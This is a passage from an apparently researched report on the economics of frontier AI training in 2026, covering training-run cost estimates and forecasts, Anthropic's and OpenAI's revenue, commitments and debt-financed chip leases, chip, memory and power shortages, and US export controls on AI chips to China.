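The price of a chip-hour also varies within a company. According to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term capacity that cost markedly more than the same computing under multi-year contracts. Two identical training runs at Anthropic could therefore cost quite different amounts, depending on which chips the company assigned to each.

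### Why figures for a 2026 run range from $0.5 billion to $5 billion

The high end of the range comes from Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, who said training a frontier model costs $3 billion to $5 billion. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported his remarks in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, but it gave no method for the estimate and didn't define training.

The low end follows from estimates for earlier models. Epoch AI's estimate of $500 million for Grok 4 covers 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. At that rate, the 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations estimated for GPT-6 Astra would cost $940 million. If chips provided 1.49 times as much computing per dollar a year later, in line with the recent average, the cost would fall to about $630 million.

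The standard formula gives higher answers for the same model. With the H800's peak speed and Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and price, GPT-6 Astra's final run would cost between $1.1 billion and $5.3 billion. Those ranges suit a Chinese company that rents older chips. If newer chips deliver twice as much computing per dollar, the range falls to between $0.6 billion and $2.6 billion. Estimates can therefore fall almost anywhere between $0.5 billion and $5 billion depending on the method and chip used, even for the same amount of compute.

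A difference in definition could have the same effect. If a final run costs $500 million and uses 9.6% of R&D compute, the share at OpenAI in 2024, then all the R&D compute costs $5.2 billion. Two people could correctly quote costs about ten times apart for the same model if one counted only the final run and the other counted all R&D compute.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that $5 billion is too high an estimate for the final run alone, at least for models released by the middle of 2026. If the company spent about $6 billion on R&D compute in the first half of the year, and final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that, all of its final runs together cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion. A single $5 billion run would have left little for experiments. Patel was more likely describing the whole cost of developing a model, or expecting the next generation to cost more. The $1.5 billion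 that Matsuoka assumed for a frontier run in 2026 is close to the upper end of this range.

The upper limit on what a training run could cost is rising quickly, though. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year. A final training run costing several billion dollars in 2027 would take no larger a share of its budget than past runs did.

### How past forecasts turned out

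*AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended a trend that OpenAI had found in data from 2012 to 2018. Training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5× a year. At that rate, a single training run would have cost more than the annual output of the US economy by about 2026. Lohn and Musser presented this as proof that the trend had to end soon. They were right, and compute has since grown more slowly, at about 5× a year.

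Their broader expectation, that developers would have to rely less on additional computing, has been less accurate. Even with slower growth, the cost of a run rose from millions of dollars to hundreds of millions. The slowdown also postponed the point at which a run would cost as much as US GDP. In 2023 Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing, put that point in the mid-2030s, according to Meyer.

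Amodei made a more specific forecast in August 2023, saying that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". The forecast was much too high if judged by the cost of final runs. OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final runs in 2024. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, including inference, so Amodei's own company cannot have trained a $10 billion model that year.

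The forecast looks more accurate if it refers to spending on equipment, since xAI had spent nearly $10 billion on expanding Colossus by 2025. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware for a run costs 10 to 100 times as much as the run, so a $500 million run is consistent with a $10 billion cluster. But they took Amodei's April 2024 restatement of the forecast to mean the cost of a run, and the wording supports that interpretation.

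For their own forecast, Cottier and colleagues extrapolated growth of 2.4× a year from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023, which gives about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. On the same path, the most expensive model of July 2025 should have cost about $300 million. Grok 4 cost an estimated $500 million, so spending was then ahead of the forecast. The estimate of $630 million to $940 million for GPT-6 Astra puts spending slightly behind the forecast in late 2026. The forecast was close, given how uncertain the individual costs are. It also has the advantage over the others that it can be tested using the same researchers' method.

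One success over less than four years does not show that the method is reliable over longer periods. In April 2024, Epoch AI's median projection for the cost of training the most expensive model of 2030 was $140 billion. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, called this "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Within a few months of that projection, Epoch AI also published a growth trend of 2.4× a year, which would lead from GPT-4's $40 million to less than $40 billion by the end of 2030.

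### How small differences in growth add up

Estimates of the growth rate differ mainly because researchers count different models over different periods. The 2.4× estimate covers the ten largest models of every kind since 2016. Sevilla's 2024 estimate was roughly 3×, based on compute growing 4× a year and the amount of computing per dollar growing 1.3×. Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5× is consistent with the faster growth in compute for language models since 2020. Company-wide spending on compute has grown about 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic, according to You.

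The estimated growth rate also depends on which model is the end point. The estimated cost of the most expensive training run grew about 3× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, but only 2.2× to 2.5× a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-6 Astra cost, yet adding it moves the estimate from one published rate towards another.

Over a year or two, this hardly matters. Growth of 3.5× gives a result about 1.5 times as high as growth of 2.4× after one year, which is well within the error for a single model. Over six years, the gap becomes

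$$\left(\frac{3.5}{2.4}\right)^6 \approx 9.6$$

The table starts with Grok 4's $500 million in 2025 and applies four growth rates, including both ends of the interval Cottier and colleagues gave for their estimate.

| Growth per year | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0× (bottom of the interval) | $4 billion | $32 billion |
| 2.4× | $7 billion | $96 billion |
| 2.9× (top of the interval) | $12 billion | $297 billion |
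| 3.5× | $21 billion | $919 billion |

By 2031, the costs projected from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of more than nine. A more accurate figure for any one model would barely narrow this range, because an error in the starting cost stays proportionally the same while an error in the growth rate compounds.

A $96 billion training run in 2031 would cost about two and a half times Anthropic's annual compute bill in late 2026. A few companies might be able to afford that if their revenue keeps rising. A $919 billion run would cost 23 times that bill.

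## Whether revenue and lenders can pay for continued growth

Revenue now covers most of Anthropic's costs but only about half of OpenAI's. Both companies rely on outside money to keep expanding. Shareholders provide some of it directly, while lenders and cloud companies pay for chips and buildings that the two companies rent. This money has been easy to find so far, but it will probably stay available only if revenue grows nearly as fast as spending on compute.

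### What customers pay

*Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. But in the first half of 2026, it had $3.45 billion of cash left over after operating costs and investment, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to calculations from the October filing in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $80 billion for those six months, but nearly all of it was a non-cash charge for the rising value of notes that convert into its shares.

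The improvement came from revenue growing faster than compute spending. At the end of 2025, Anthropic took in about 67 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, and by the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08. This fell to about $1.71 in the third quarter because revenue grew by 47% while compute spending grew by more than 75%.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts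 and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. It reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the $40 billion it would take in over a year at the third-quarter rate. Growth may also have stalled. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

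OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are hard to compare because the companies count sales differently. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Axios reported in October that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted such sales in full. On that basis, OpenAI's revenue was about the same as Anthropic's, which works out at $68 billion a year based on the third quarter.

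You and Bye found that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. They thought coding agents might have caused a temporary surge, much as ChatGPT did in 2023. Revenue could keep rising quickly if each more capable model can do new kinds of work, but growth will fade if customers are mostly catching up with what models can already do. Growth seems to have slowed somewhat in the autumn, though the figures cover only a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's weaker quarter to a temporary dip in the quality of its models and expected growth to pick up again.

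### What shareholders have provided and what Anthropic owes

Anthropic has large cash reserves despite its operating loss. Mowshowitz noted that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. In November it listed on the Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Sales of further shares and a private placement brought the total to about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Including the cash, short-term investments and unused credit it had at the end of September, Anthropic has roughly $260 billion available.

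Its commitments are much larger, at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A draft prospectus from September, when commitments totaled $518 billion, shows that most of them would be hard to get out of.

| Supplier | Commitment | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google, to 2033 | at least $111.1 billion | No, it must pay for any shortfall |
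| Amazon, to 2036 | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| xAI, to 2029 | up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft, to 2033 | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |

According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and nearly half falls due before the end of 2030.

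About $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated, which leaves about $680 billion that Anthropic owes even if demand falls. But Almazora reports that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts, and that two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

The near-term payments of $69.8 billion are about 1.75 times Anthropic's current annual compute bill of almost $40 billion, so revenue does not have to grow fast to cover them. But according to Epoch AI, that bill has been growing about 4× a year, and OpenAI's about 3×. Another year at 4× would take Anthropic's bill to about $160 billion, so the signed contracts cover only part of continued growth at the recent pace.

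### How lenders paid for $34.5 billion of chips

Anthropic can use chips long before it could afford to buy them, because lenders pay for them first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys the chips, already mounted in racks, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the collateral.

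Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. For example, if Anthropic defaulted while the whole debt was outstanding and the racks sold for $12 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $12 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $18 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. Broadcom's liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

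The difference of 2.75 percentage points saves $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Some of that saving comes from the A2 lenders' right to be repaid first, not from the guarantee. A lower rate also reduces Anthropic's payments only modestly. Repaying $34.5 billion in five equal annual instalments would cost about $8.2 billion a year at 6% interest and $8.8 billion at 8.5%. The guarantee probably matters more for attracting lenders who would not otherwise take the risk than for lowering the rate.

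Five data centres for Anthropic have $15.2 billion of debt under a similar arrangement. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the computing capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner, still carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because construction could run late.

Lenders were willing to finance expected growth. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the plans, and investors arranged much of the debt before revenue surged in 2026. Forkast reports that a similar second deal, still preliminary, would add $36 billion. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

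None of this shows that Anthropic will repay the money, because the racks have only begun to arrive, the lease has almost no payment record, and 87% of the debt relies partly on Broadcom's credit. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI collapsed, which would also reduce the resale value of the racks and Broadcom's income. The backers hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If Broadcom supported all of it on the same terms, its guarantees could approach $600 billion.

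### Signs of strain

Cloud companies used to build data centres largely from their own earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Deutsche Bank thought cloud companies had already passed that point by July, as 张 (2026) reported in *德银2026“WOW图表”来了*. After that, they can keep expanding only by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings.

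The Bank of England warned in late November that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The chipmaker AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply Anthropic with computing expected to be worth more than $20 billion, so some of AMD's investment could return to it as sales.

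Share prices fell too. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares.

Yet investors bought Anthropic's shares two weeks after the November drop. The company sold them at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and they opened 34% higher (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion some had expected, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI had lowered its own target to $1.25 trillion. Demand for chips also held up. The price of renting one for a year had risen by about a third in twelve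 months, according to Deutsche Bank figures cited in 张's *生存还是毁灭？*. Raising money has become more expensive and investors are more selective, but a leading developer could still raise a record amount.

### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion estimate

In October 2026 Deutsche Bank estimated the requirements for training a model with human-level general abilities, according to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026). It assumed a four-month run of 10³⁰ FLOP, about 1,100 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That would need about 7.8 million of Nvidia's current Vera Rubin chips, 26 gigawatts of power and $900 billion of hardware. The price is about $35 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's $38 billion for a typical data centre. The 10³⁰ figure is the weakest assumption, because nobody knows how much compute such a model would need.

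The $900 billion is also the price of buying the hardware. If the hardware loses 28% of its value a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, the run would use up about a tenth of that price, or roughly $90 billion. Deutsche Bank used a similar proportion for 2030, when it thought the hardware might cost $200 billion and a single run about $20 billion. For the price to fall that far, computing per dollar would have to improve by about 45% a year, in line with the recent trend. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, it would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in early 2031.

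Anthropic's reserves of about $260 billion would cover $200 billion of hardware but leave little for anything else. The company would more likely lease the equipment, which would again require lenders willing to pay for it up front.

### How long a profit would last

A profitable developer can quickly need outside money again if its compute spending grows faster than its revenue. Suppose spending grows 3× a year and revenue 2×, while other costs stay at a fixed share of revenue. If compute takes a share *c* of revenue and profit a share *m*, the profit disappears after

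$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + m/c)}{\ln(3/2)}$$

years. In Anthropic's third quarter, compute took 58% of revenue and the adjusted profit margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges, was 15%. The profit would last about seven months. The table shows what would happen at annual rates, starting from that quarter.

| Years later | Revenue | Compute | Other costs | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
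| 0 | $68 billion | $40 billion | $18 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $136 billion | $119 billion | $36 billion | −$19 billion |
| 2 | $271 billion | $356 billion | $72 billion | −$157 billion |
| 3 | $543 billion | $1,070 billion | $144 billion | −$670 billion |

A higher margin would not help for long. If compute took only 43% of revenue and the margin were 30%, the profit would last 16 months. Faster revenue growth would help about as much. If revenue grew 2.5× a year, the original 15% margin would last 15 months. Anthropic's $260 billion would cover the accumulated shortfall until about spring 2029.

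These growth rates are illustrative, and Anthropic's revenue grew much faster over the past year, increasing twelvefold. OpenAI's revenue and compute spending have both been growing about 3× a year. If all its costs grow at that rate too, its losses will also triple, and a quarterly loss of $10.9 billion would become about $33 billion a year later. Either company could slow its spending before it ran out of money, but only on computing it has not already contracted to buy.

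## How far chips, memory and power limit training

A developer can use only the chips that factories make and the power that data centres can supply, however much money it raises. In 2026 the tightest shortage is of chips, especially the memory they contain. A leading developer that keeps growing at the recent pace will run out of chips to buy within two or three years. Chinese developers already have far fewer chips, partly because the US government restricts what they can buy.

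### Where the shortages arise

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips. TSMC prints nearly all of these designs onto silicon discs called wafers, mostly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer yields many logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC packages it with the logic on a thin layer of silicon wiring. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, production can grow only as fast as the slowest step.

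According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the bottleneck in AI chip production from late 2024 to early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025. By the second half of that year, the same four companies were using almost all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200.

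Memory made up 63% of component costs at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the share would still be between 54% and 73% if every price estimate were off by a wide margin. The four companies' spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

Logic dies have been easier to get because phones and computers use them too. By Epoch AI's estimate, AI chips took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025, so their designers could get more by outbidding phone makers. Getting more is becoming harder. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest Nvidia and Google chips, went from about 70% busy in early 2025 to full by the end of the year. TSMC put off maintenance to produce more, and it has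 already sold its capacity for the next generation, 2-nanometre chips, through 2028.

### Why factories have not caught up

TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off a surge in demand for AI chips. CNAS attributes this partly to the pandemic, when customers ordered extra chips to be sure of getting some. Manufacturers expanded to meet those orders, then lost money when the demand turned out to be false. Many such cycles have cut the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real.

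A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so one started in 2026 will add little supply before 2028. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027, while the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could continue until 2030. Memory makers can switch existing production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but each gigabyte uses three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory. That leaves less ordinary memory for phones and computers, and some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

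Chip output is still growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Much of the growth comes from better chips. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

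### Buildings and power

An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. AI data centres worldwide need tens of gigawatts in total, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a billion dollars' worth of new chips needs about as much electricity as a billion dollars' worth of old ones. Power demand therefore rises with spending, even as chips become more efficient.

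CNAS found that power was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025. Packaging and memory were also scarce in those years. Chipmakers sold everything they could produce, and some buyers still lacked the power to run their chips. The main constraint differs by company. Microsoft named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that chips had replaced power as their problem. Each shortage can also prolong the other. For example, a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

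Power equipment has the same problem as chips. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that makers of gas turbines were reluctant to multiply their output after a decade of flat sales. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build. At 5× a year, training compute would grow almost thirtyfold in that time, so developers have to commit to a building long before they know what they will train there.

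The largest sites have nevertheless grown fast enough for training. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3× a year. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

To compare these sites with a training run, assume the H100's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and a utilisation of 0.3. In a day, Colossus 2 could then perform

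$$1.5\times10^{6} \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.3 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.8\times10^{25}$$

operations. The 9.4 × 10²⁶ estimated for GPT-6 Astra would take it about 24 days. Hyperion could perform ten times as many in 100 days. On the current trend, the largest run would be roughly six to nine times the size of GPT-6 Astra's by early 2028, so one site would still be enough if its owner used all of it for training.

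### How long training can outgrow chip supply

Training compute has been growing twice as fast as chip sales. A developer can sustain this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's computing. Let *s*₀ be its starting share, *g* the factor by which its computing grows each year, and *w* the factor for the world as a whole. Its share after *t* years, and the time *T* until it needs every chip in the world, are

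$$s(t) = s_0\left(\frac{g}{w}\right)^t, \qquad T = \frac{\ln(1/s_0)}{\ln(g/w)}$$

OpenAI had roughly 12% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If a developer with that share grows 5× a year and the world grows 2.5×, its share doubles annually and

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/0.12)}{\ln(5/2.5)} \approx 3.1 \text{ years}$$

It would run into trouble sooner than that, because a fast-growing developer needs a larger share of new chips than of existing ones. When its computing grows fivefold in a year, 80% of its year-end total is new, compared with only 60% for the world. The developer's share of the year's new chips is therefore its share of all chips multiplied by 0.8/0.6.

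| Years later | Share of all chips | Share of that year's new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 32% |
| 2 | 48% | 64% |
| 3 | 96% | 128% |

In the third year the developer would need more chips than the world makes. It could grow that much only by taking over chips that other companies already use, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1.

The result is sensitive to the growth rates. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× for the growth in training compute. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while quarterly sales grew 2.5×. The two rates should converge if sales keep growing at the same pace.

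| Assumptions | Years until the developer needs every chip |
|---|---|
| 12% share, developer grows 5×, world grows 2.5× | 3.1 |
| Starting share of 10% | 3.3 |
| Starting share of 15% | 2.7 |
| Developer grows 6× | 2.4 |
| Developer grows 4× | 4.5 |
| World grows 3× | 4.2 |
| Developer grows 4×, world grows 3× | 7.4 |

The last row is closest to what OpenAI did in 2025, when its total computing grew about fourfold. The 5× rate describes the largest training runs. No developer will get every chip. In the original example, a developer that could obtain at most half of them would reach its limit after 2.1 years. Competition shortens the time further. If the five leading developers started with 45% of the chips between them and all grew 5× a year, they would need every chip within 14 months.

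Edelman and Ho noted that a developer can also enlarge its final training runs by taking chips away from other work. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025. If a developer had 12% of them and used them all for one training run, at the same utilisation as before, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That would allow one more year of fivefold growth, near the low end of Edelman and Ho's estimate of one to two years.

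Epoch AI calculated that once the leaders hold most of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, and to grow about 2.7× a year if chips keep improving at the recent rate. At 2.7× a year, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would rise to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thought such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Progress would continue even if spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips and each generation is better than the last.

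### The 2026 compute crunch

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude began hitting their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at busy times, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million a week. Heim pointed out that flat-rate plans suit most internet services because heavy users cost little more to serve than light ones, whereas someone who uses AI ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve.

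Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure the shortage. It estimated supply as if 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, all ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. The chips first process a user's whole request at once, at a rate limited by their arithmetic speed. They then write the answer one token at a time, at a rate that depends mainly on their memory speed. For each new token, a rack of 72 chips has to read all 500 gigabytes of the model's parameters, but it can write tokens for hundreds of users in the same pass. It also has to read stored data from each user's conversation, so it can serve far fewer users at once when requests are long.

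| Length of request, in tokens | Tokens the chips could write per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000, typical of coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

These figures have been reduced by more than a third to match tests on real hardware. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. At the end of 2025, the chips could have met that whole range of demand if requests were short or medium in length, but not the upper end if they were long.

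Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing about 3.4× a year and demand about 10×. At those rates, demand that starts at a fifth of supply overtakes it in 18 months. The demand figure is much weaker because it comes from counts of tokens at Google and across the industry, which mix large models with small ones and include the effect of price cuts. Matsuoka put the underlying growth in demand at only two- to threefold, at which rate supply would keep up. Supply has also grown faster than Epoch AI first estimated. By November, its estimate of the capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold.

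Prices are clearer evidence of a shortage in 2026 than token counts are. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, when the chip was new, even though older chips normally get cheaper as better ones appear.

Serving customers takes chips that could otherwise be used to train models. Heim cited reports that about 60% of computing at leading companies went to research and training. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and uses 60 for research and training and 40 to serve customers. A year later it has 300 units, but customers need five times as much as before, or 200 units. That leaves 100 units for research and training, an increase of only two thirds, although the developer's total computing has tripled.

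Some of the conflict comes from timing. Customers use AI most during the day, and Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Anthropic could also buy more capacity, but Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, because the company would go bankrupt if demand fell short. When Anthropic tightened its usage limits, OpenAI said it would double its own.

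Anthropic's later accounts suggest that the shortage affected customers more than it affected research, since less than a third of the company's compute spending for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. A developer that puts research first can keep training through a shortage, but it gives up some of the revenue that would pay for later models.

### US rules on chips for China

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200.

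Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Uncertainty about the rules had already stalled sales in March, CNAS reports, and Nvidia responded by moving some of its TSMC capacity from H200s to Vera Rubin chips for American firms. Making older chips for China can therefore leave fewer newer ones for American developers.

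Two rules in 2026 dealt with Chinese companies that operate abroad. In one, the Commerce Department confirmed on 31 May that a seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries, though some officials denied that this gap had existed.

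The other rule concerns renting. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November the Commerce Department began to close this route. Exporters will need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to firms in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027. The rule also extends licence requirements to five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

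The rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need closer scrutiny (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*), so how much it restricts depends on who enforces it. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales when it issued the rule, the week President Trump was due to visit China.

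### What China can make itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Together they will provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents expected from Nvidia. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each will have roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

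For Huawei, too, the tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese buyers stocked up before the US restricted HBM sales to China at the end of 2024, and Samsung alone sent them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stockpile in 2026. Epoch also estimates that half of Huawei's chips this year will use a slower kind of memory, and that China makes enough HBM for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

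More smuggled memory would not close the gap either. If Huawei obtained ten times as much usable HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese factories, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. By then the weaker performance of its chips would matter more. The controls keep advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

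Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $50,000 for each. Horinger also needs about a third more power for the same computing capacity.

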